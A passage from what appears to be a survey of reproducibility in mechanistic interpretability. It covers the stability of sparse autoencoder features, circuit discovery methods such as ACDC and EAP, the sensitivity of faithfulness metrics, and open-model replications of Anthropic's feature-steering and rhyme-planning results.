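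Researchers looked for merged features by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the original features.

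In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that basic units may exist after all. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most K features on a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any dictionary smaller than this list that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. No dictionary can describe every activation exactly using fewer than K features at a time. The result does not apply to the coloured shapes because blue and square always occur at the same relative strength, so a single direction can replace both.

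A second theorem predicts that a small dictionary with suitable sparsity will recover the most common basic features, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew but returned in the largest ones.

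These results conflict less than they seem to, because Leask and colleagues measure how much of the larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues measure how much of the smaller one survives. Even if all 768 features survived in a dictionary of 1,536, half of the larger dictionary could still be new. The teams disagree mainly over whether the surviving features are basic units. The atomic theory predicts that features will survive, but a common combination such as "blue square" might survive too.

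It is also unclear whether larger dictionaries are less stable across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size at layer 7, the share of unstable features fell from 8.0 to 5.1 per cent in GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent in Pythia 160M.

### More training data

A dictionary can become good at reconstructing activations long before its features stabilise. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than with 500 million. The table gives the feature-matching results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token instead of the exact number on each token.

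| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| L1 penalty | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The third column is a weak test, because the encoder and decoder can both match a feature to the same partner even when the two features are not very similar. In one such pair, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

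The figures may also be higher than a new seed would give, because the two runs appear to have started from the same initial weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other), which would be very unlikely if the initial weights had been different.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, as the data grow, if four conditions hold:

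1. Both runs have the same training objective.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over the whole population.
3. Training finds the best solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their numbering.

The fourth condition is identifiability. Runs may disagree because either the third or the fourth condition fails. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the third, because the training objective has many local optima where a run can get stuck. Under the subspace explanation, the fourth may fail because several sets of features can do equally well. More data mainly helps with the second condition, which may be why the share of unstable features in GPT-2 stopped falling.

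### Making features more stable

The simplest remedy is to change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Method | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
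| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features but explains about six percentage points less of the variance than TopK with a similar number of active features. JumpReLU loses less than one percentage point and still reduces the share of unstable features by about two thirds.

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal dictionaries for vision models. These restrict the features more directly by tying them to typical examples derived from the training data. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

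Another approach is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added this term to the training objective:

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

In the language-model experiments, the decoder vectors had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. On Pythia 70M, the share of working features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also disabled about 90 per cent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features working in one setting. The number of recurring features therefore grew much less than their share did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

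The penalty also seemed to make features better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the generated text. Among features with a valid description, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. Every feature had a valid description without the penalty, but 115 of the 300 sampled features had none with it. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the 13.0 per cent to 8.0. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

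Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many training runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and trained the resulting dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. It did slightly better on interpretability and on detecting concepts with a single feature, but slightly worse on two tests in which features are removed to change a classifier's behaviour. After this training, some features were less likely to reappear, which suggests that unstable features are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

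Pooling requires several full training runs to produce one dictionary, though a modest number is enough. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility when individual features are the object of study, but they do not recommend automatically using the largest available dataset when the goal is good reconstruction.

Stability is not a sufficient goal, because fixing the seed makes a dictionary perfectly repeatable without providing any evidence that its features belong to the language model. Agreement between independent runs is more informative, particularly since the share of stable features drops sharply when the language model has random weights. But a strong constraint can also make runs agree by leaving them few alternatives.

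### When the language model itself is retrained

The comparisons between seeds all kept the language model fixed. If the model is retrained, directions can't be compared directly, because the first axis in one model's activation space doesn't correspond to the first axis in the other's. Researchers then have to compare what the units do, for example by running both models on the same text. Leask and colleagues found that activations are a reasonable substitute for directions within one model. Among features with a cosine above 0.5, similarity in direction and activation were closely related, with an R² of 0.87.

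Trott took this approach to find the heads that attend to the preceding token in each seed. If A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that head h directs from token i to token j, the score for a sentence with n tokens is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

A score of 0.6 means that, on average, 60 per cent of the head's attention goes to the preceding token. Trott calculated this score at 16 points during training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model. A single curve, fitted to all seeds and all four model sizes, explained 95 per cent of the variation in that highest score. Larger models developed such heads earlier and faster, and reached higher maximum scores.

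The curve follows the highest score, so it shows that each model acquires at least one such head at about the same time, but not that the same head keeps the role throughout training. Trott also tried dividing each token's attention to the preceding token by its attention to itself. This gave the same timing for the heads' development but different positions, so the finding about timing is more robust. Trott adds that a head's attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of its function.

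Induction heads are a promising candidate for a mechanism that recurs across models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. Trott cites studies that found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar development during training. Induction heads also work together with a head that attends to the preceding token. Researchers can therefore test whether a newly trained model contains both kinds of head, and whether the induction heads appear at the expected approximate depth and stage of training.

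## Circuits: from manual analysis to search algorithms

Induction heads depend on other heads, so describing one of them explains only part of a behaviour. A fuller explanation covers the whole circuit, including the connections between its components. A claim about a circuit is more detailed than one about a single neuron, and researchers have to make more choices to reach it.

### Finding a circuit by hand

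The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for this circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the margin by which the model scores the correct name above the other name. The correct name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average margin was 3.56.

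The team worked backwards from the answer using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen connections. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, which have no right answer because no name repeats. The team first found the heads that directly affected the answer, then the heads that influenced those, and so on. This produced 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps:

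1. Duplicate token heads respond at the second "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and previous token heads give the model a second way to detect the repeat. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. The team found the seventh class, backup name movers, when it ablated all the name movers and the margin fell by only 5 per cent because the backups had taken over.

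Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they compared the circuit with the whole model. When they held every head outside the circuit at an average activation, the margin fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. To test minimality, they checked whether the circuit needed every head. Each head accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original margin, though sometimes only after they had removed certain other heads.

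The third criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time, but not when it searched for the worst combinations. One combination produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original margin. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the full circuit did. Selecting for faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured a circuit that omits heads the model can use when others are removed.

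The account also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repeats, repeating both names should confuse it. With an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

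Anyone repeating the search would have to make several judgement calls. The team took its average activations from the three-name sentences, because averages over the original sentences would have kept information that helps with the task. It investigated only attention heads, although ablating all the feed-forward blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. It kept the eight backup heads with the largest direct effect, even though they behaved in different ways. It also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

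### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down the workflow that this and similar studies had followed, and automated its most laborious part, the long series of patching experiments. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), needs four things from the researcher:

1. A graph of the model. Its nodes might be attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges the connections from earlier nodes to later ones. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.
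2. Prompts that produce the behaviour, each paired with a corrupted prompt that doesn't.
3. A metric, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. It is zero when they are identical.
4. A threshold, τ.

ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what passes along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H is the circuit so far and H_new is the same circuit without this edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

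D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. They covered all five component types in the manual circuit. On IOI, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Two of the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the nine include any previous token heads. The negative name movers appeared only when the threshold was about 14 times lower, and that run also returned heads that were not in the manual circuit.

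At the higher thresholds, ACDC made few false discoveries but missed a lot. The researchers' version of the manual Greater-Than circuit has 262 edges, so 68 is about a quarter of them. Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separated each manual circuit's edges from the rest over a range of thresholds. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the docstring task, the model fills in a variable name in a Python function's documentation.

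| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Changing one setting can reduce circuit recovery from good to no better than chance, and can change which algorithm looks best. With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, ACDC beat two other methods on all three tasks, but with each task's own metric it did worse than both on Greater-Than and IOI.

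A manual circuit is also an imperfect reference for scoring search algorithms. On the docstring task, ACDC included a head that was missing from the main manual circuit but that the original researchers had later added to improve performance. Scoring ACDC against the main circuit would count that head as an error.

The edges ACDC keeps also depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose a node is active if either head A or head B is active, and both are. Deleting the edge from A changes nothing, because B is enough, so ACDC deletes it. Deleting the edge from B would then deactivate the node, so ACDC keeps it. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny model with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. Backup heads create a similar problem in real models, and a sparse probe selects between two nearly identical neurons in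 much the same arbitrary way.

### Faster approximations

Testing edges one by one is slow. Measuring every edge in GPT-2 small exactly on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs of the model, according to the formula in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025). Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together from gradients. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that activation. If the activation would fall by 0.5 and the metric falls by 2 for each unit the activation falls, the estimated effect is a drop of 1. This works well when the metric changes roughly linearly with the activation. In the example with heads A and B, a small change to either has no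 effect, so both gradients are zero and EAP would miss both heads. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, using integrated gradients as the search for knowledge neurons did.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Most studies judge the circuits these methods find by their faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with, and which tokens to ablate them at. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

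They then recalculated the score for the IOI circuit, originally 87 per cent. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Using activations from single three-name sentences instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every token instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. One of these combinations, edge ablation at specific tokens, matches the original description of the circuit most closely.

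Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave much higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model differ on many prompts.

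Miller and colleagues argue that researchers must define the task more precisely before they can say which ablation gives the true score. They demonstrate this on small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same in the clean and corrupted inputs. The edge is therefore essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under patching from a corrupted input, which preserves it.

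ACDC had scored only 0.68 and 0.20 on two of these models with corrupted inputs because the reference circuits assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuits to the ablation used, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly. The type of ablation also matters for IOI, where mean ablation tests only how GPT-2 chooses between names, while zero ablation tests both that and whatever makes it output a name at all.

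### How much circuits vary

A team could fix all these settings and still get a different circuit from a new sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. An edge has a causal effect on each pair of prompts, and the researcher averages these effects over a sample, then applies a selection rule to the averages to get a circuit. They studied three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They also reworded the prompts, changed the corruption and varied the search settings.

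They found that exact effects varied widely between prompts, that the gradient approximations added further noise, and that the resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. They calculated exact effects only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so the evidence on exact effects comes from one model and task.

A larger sample reduces the error in each average, but even small errors can change which edges pass the cut-off. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts will typically be off by about 0.1. An edge whose true average is 0.05 above the cut-off would then fall below it in about three samples out of ten. With thousands of edges, many are likely to be that close. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes.

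### Explanation Multiplicity

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether such differences could lead two analysts with the same model and software to submit contradictory accounts under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under every combination of seven choices, taking all the options from published code. The last column of the table gives the result of fixing each choice.

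| Choice | Options | Reduction in flip rate when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 0.1377 |
| Ablation method | 7 | 0.0302 |
| Objective for scoring edges | 7 | 0.0298 |
| Size threshold | 3 | 0.0246 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.0224 |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 0.0084 |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 5 | 0.0009 |

One of the seven objectives crashed in every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 returned a circuit; in the others, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it involved few or many components.

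The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. If six out of ten combinations led to one statement and four led to another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. The measured rate was 0.7316. The highest possible value for nine statements, reached when all are equally common, is about 0.89. The most common statement, which 41 per cent of the combinations led to, placed the behaviour in early layers. The second most common, at 28 per cent, placed it in late layers.

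The evaluation metric had the most influence, but fixing it only lowered the flip rate to 0.5939. Fixing the metric means counting only pairs of combinations that use the same metric, and these pairs can still differ in the six other choices. Choices can also interact. For example, one ablation method might point to early layers under metric 1 and late layers under metric 2, while another does the reverse. Fixing the metric would not reduce that disagreement. The seed's tiny contribution also doesn't mean that changing only the seed is harmless, because most pairs with the same seed differ in other ways.

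The figure of 0.5939 also depends heavily on one metric. Comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, almost always yielded a circuit, while the other three metrics usually yielded none, so it accounts for about 77 per cent of the pairs that share a metric. Requiring everyone to use another metric could give a rather different flip rate.

Much of the overall disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits, so the searches did better than random selection. But the lower figure includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges, all of which led to the same statement. Circuits with ten edges disagreed 45 per cent of the time. Size also affects the reported overlap, a median Jaccard similarity of 0.04. A ten-edge circuit entirely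 inside a 10,000-edge one would have a similarity to it of only 0.001.

Mahale also found that the circuits did not behave interchangeably. At every size, two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right only slightly more often than chance. However, the smallest circuits, which had ten edges and made up a third of the total, were right only about 51 per cent of the time, close to guessing between two names. Many analysts would reject a circuit that can't do the task. The headline rate therefore measures disagreement among settings that published software offers, and the rate among circuits that pass a basic performance check could be lower. The study covers one model and one task. As of August 2026, a replication on Pythia 160M had its success criteria fixed but had not been run.

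### Common tests for circuits

A shared evaluation can reduce this freedom. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, supports the value of attribution methods, which include EAP, but casts doubt on SAE features as a way of representing known causal variables. A benchmark makes scores comparable, but if Miller and colleagues are right, its ranking of circuit methods holds only for the ablations and metrics it uses. Its developers also plan to keep extending it, so published scores should be reported with the version used.

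Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead test individual circuits against three ideals:

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
2. Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model. Any relationship means that the circuit left out something relevant.
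3. Minimality: removing an edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the team adds random paths to the circuit and then removes edges from them.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work, two of which came from compiled programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
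| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the original table appears to have the meaning of its ticks and crosses reversed, but the text makes clear which circuits passed.)

The IOI circuit's failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributed, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges, and could first remove other heads that might compensate. Shi and colleagues removed one edge at a time from the complete circuit, so an edge would look unnecessary if others could compensate for it.

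A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much. If the model's margin were always 3.6 and the circuit's always 3.5, the circuit would do worse on every prompt and fail, although it keeps 97 per cent of the margin. A circuit whose margin alternated between 0 and 7 would pass, because it would do better than the model on half the prompts. Shi and colleagues report that the four circuits from trained models were far from random, though in two cases removing a fifth of the edges made little difference.

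Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not provide enough evidence against the ideal, so a circuit can pass more easily when the sample is small. Test results also depend on the choice of ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends, but warns that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour. Testing one circuit at a time can't rule that out, because a different circuit might pass the same tests.

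## Repeating results first reported on closed models

Anyone can download GPT-2 and check the circuits that researchers have reported in it. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude, because the developers keep the weights private. Some of the best-known findings about Claude also rest on dictionaries of features that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

Outsiders can't re-run a study of a closed model, because a re-run needs the original model, data and code. They also can't try new prompts or train a new dictionary on the same model. They can only do a generalisation test on a different model. If the test succeeds, the finding holds more widely, but the original figures remain unchecked. If it fails, the original finding may have been wrong, or it may have been right about Claude but not carry over to the other model.

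Some results from closed models also depend on judgements that outsiders can't repeat. According to Shi and colleagues, one Anthropic team judged that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The survey found no replication of a 2026 report on which parts of an activation drive a proprietary model's choice of words. Releasing the weights would help but would not be enough, because a dictionary trained from a new seed would contain partly different features.

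### Scaling Monosemanticity on an open model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in several languages or in both text and images. The team also steered the model with features. When they fixed a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

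Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also has features that people can interpret and use for steering. They used a public set of autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by the language model o4-mini.

The basic results reproduced. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialist words such as "portafilter". Its activation also rose steadily over four groups of sentences, from those unrelated to coffee to those clearly about it. Steering worked in both directions. Turning the feature up changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed the mention of coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast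 drink from Brazil.

More abstract features also worked, including one for regret and sadness and one for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". But the results depended heavily on the strength of the intervention, as the table shows.

| Feature label (shortened) | Layer | Coefficient | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 18 | 2 | Favourite drink: margarita becomes coffee |
| Regret and sadness | 17 | 10 | Cheerful openings lead to sad stories |
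| Tennis | 16 | 1 | Favourite sport: baseball becomes soccer |
| Tennis | 16 | 2 | Favourite sport: baseball becomes tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | Favourite drink: margarita becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 6 and 8 | Hot tea comes first and coffee later; at 8 the grammar starts to fail |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird: hummingbird becomes American robin |

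A steering coefficient that suits one feature can be too weak or too strong for another. Anthropic researchers reported a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5, where steering did little harm to a model's scores on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that the scores might have held up because the steering barely had any effect.

Some of the odd results may simply be due to chance in sampling. The study gives one continuation for each setting, sampled with a fixed seed. A slight shift in the probabilities can change which word is sampled, so "soccer" may reveal little about the tennis feature. Repeating each prompt with many seeds, and steering with random features for comparison, would have helped to settle this.

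The coefficients are also hard to compare with the original ones, which were multiples of a feature's maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues describe theirs in two ways. In the main text, they add a multiple of the feature's current activation, which would do nothing to an inactive feature because its activation is zero. In the appendix, they multiply the coefficient by the feature's vector, which would work on any prompt. A team repeating the work would need to know which description is right.

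Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little influence in late ones. They judged this by reading outputs rather than by measurement, but it supports the decision by Templeton and colleagues to study a middle layer.

#### Labels and context

The labels were less reliable than the steering. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff" rather than the drink. The original study did not examine layers this late, but the middle layers of Llama had similar problems. A "Morocco" feature in layer 18 responded to "morsel" and "morals".

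Other features depended on context in ways their labels did not indicate. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared how strongly the five features responded to each list. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, and guessing would be expected to get one right. For the list chosen to suit "references to coffee and its cultural significance", three of the other four features responded more strongly than the one with that label. Someone steering the model towards that subject could not have relied on the labels to choose a feature.

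These failures are not direct evidence that the same would happen with Claude. The largest dictionary for Claude had about a thousand times as many features as each Llama dictionary, and larger dictionaries divide concepts differently. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary with one million features and eleven in the one with 34 million. The labels for Llama also came from a different model, so the failures may be due to the labels rather than the features.

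Ronge and colleagues present selected examples and do not estimate how common the failures are. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern for anyone who wants to use the method for safety. That is reasonable, since a rare failure can matter for safety, but it leaves open what share of features behave as their labels suggest. They add that published demonstrations tend to feature the most successful cases, so that share is also an open question for Claude.

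They also recommend judging features by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them. Templeton and colleagues had found that a gradient-based estimate predicted the effect of removing a feature much better than the feature's activation did.

### The rhyme-planning result

In the second case, from 2025, a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model generated a second line ending in "rabbit". The team wanted to know whether the model had selected "rabbit" before it began the line or only when it reached the last word.

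To find out, the team used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one feed-forward block, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The team worked backwards from the completed line and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline, the token that separates the two lines. It then suppressed both features and injected one for "green", which changed the last word only when the team intervened at the newline, several words before the rhyme.

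In a wider test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The team had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model does not always plan.

Éric Jacopin tested how far this result generalises in *Planning or Improvisation?*, published in September 2026. He split the result into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the planned word. The first claim alone is not evidence of planning, because an intervention at the last position before the rhyme could just push the model towards a different next word.

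### Seven combinations of open models and transcoders

Jacopin used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, which he estimates are roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main experiment covered seven combinations of model, cross-layer transcoder and rhyme. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme, such as one ending "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for another word, and repeated this at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths.

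In six of the seven combinations, the intervention had its effect at the final token, and in the seventh, one token earlier. Intervening at a newline never changed the injected word's probability, at any strength. In an analysis of 444 further pairs of prompts and injected rhymes, the effect was also at the final token in all 247 pairs where it was detectable.

Only two of the seven combinations produced an effect large enough to change the text. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other five, it never exceeded 0.01, even though in one of them it rose 33,860-fold, to 0.009.

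Random features also had their greatest effect at the final token, so any intervention probably has the most influence on the next word there. But their effects were far smaller. The highest probability that a random feature gave to the word it promoted most was about 0.000004 in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama. The choice of feature therefore mattered in those two models, but the position of the effect is weak evidence of when they select a rhyme.

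When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also cut the poems off at the newline before the last line, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line. In one set of tests on Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

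In that set, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the injected rhyme group, compared with 21 without intervention. However, the injected word, "around", belongs to its own rhyme group, so a line could count as a success by repeating it. When Jacopin left out every line containing the injected word, the count was zero with the intervention and 17 without it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the original count did not support a change of rhyme either. The test could have detected success rates as low as about 1 to 6 per cent, depending on the combination of model and transcoder, far below the 70 per cent in Claude.

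### Patching the newline

All of these tests depended on finding the right features. Jacopin avoided this by patching the newline's entire activation at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, without a transcoder. The replacement came from a poem that was identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme. If the newline's activation carried a plan for the rhyme, the patch should have transferred it.

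The model then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Gemma doesn't rhyme very reliably, so even a complete transfer would not have changed every line. But without patching, Gemma produced the poem's own rhyme in 357 lines, which suggests a complete transfer could have changed several hundred.

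The newline did carry some information about the previous line, but Gemma didn't use it to choose a rhyme several words later. The newline's activations differed between the two poems, and after patching, the new line began with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times instead of 4. The result applies to one model, because Llama rhymed too rarely on poems of this form for the test to work.

### Planning in larger models

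In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied larger models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the original study of Claude, so the team was not wholly independent.

They set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later one. A model that will always output "Austin" after "The capital of Texas is" may represent "Austin" early, but it can write "is" without using that representation.

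The simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it produces the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models chose "an" correctly more often, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

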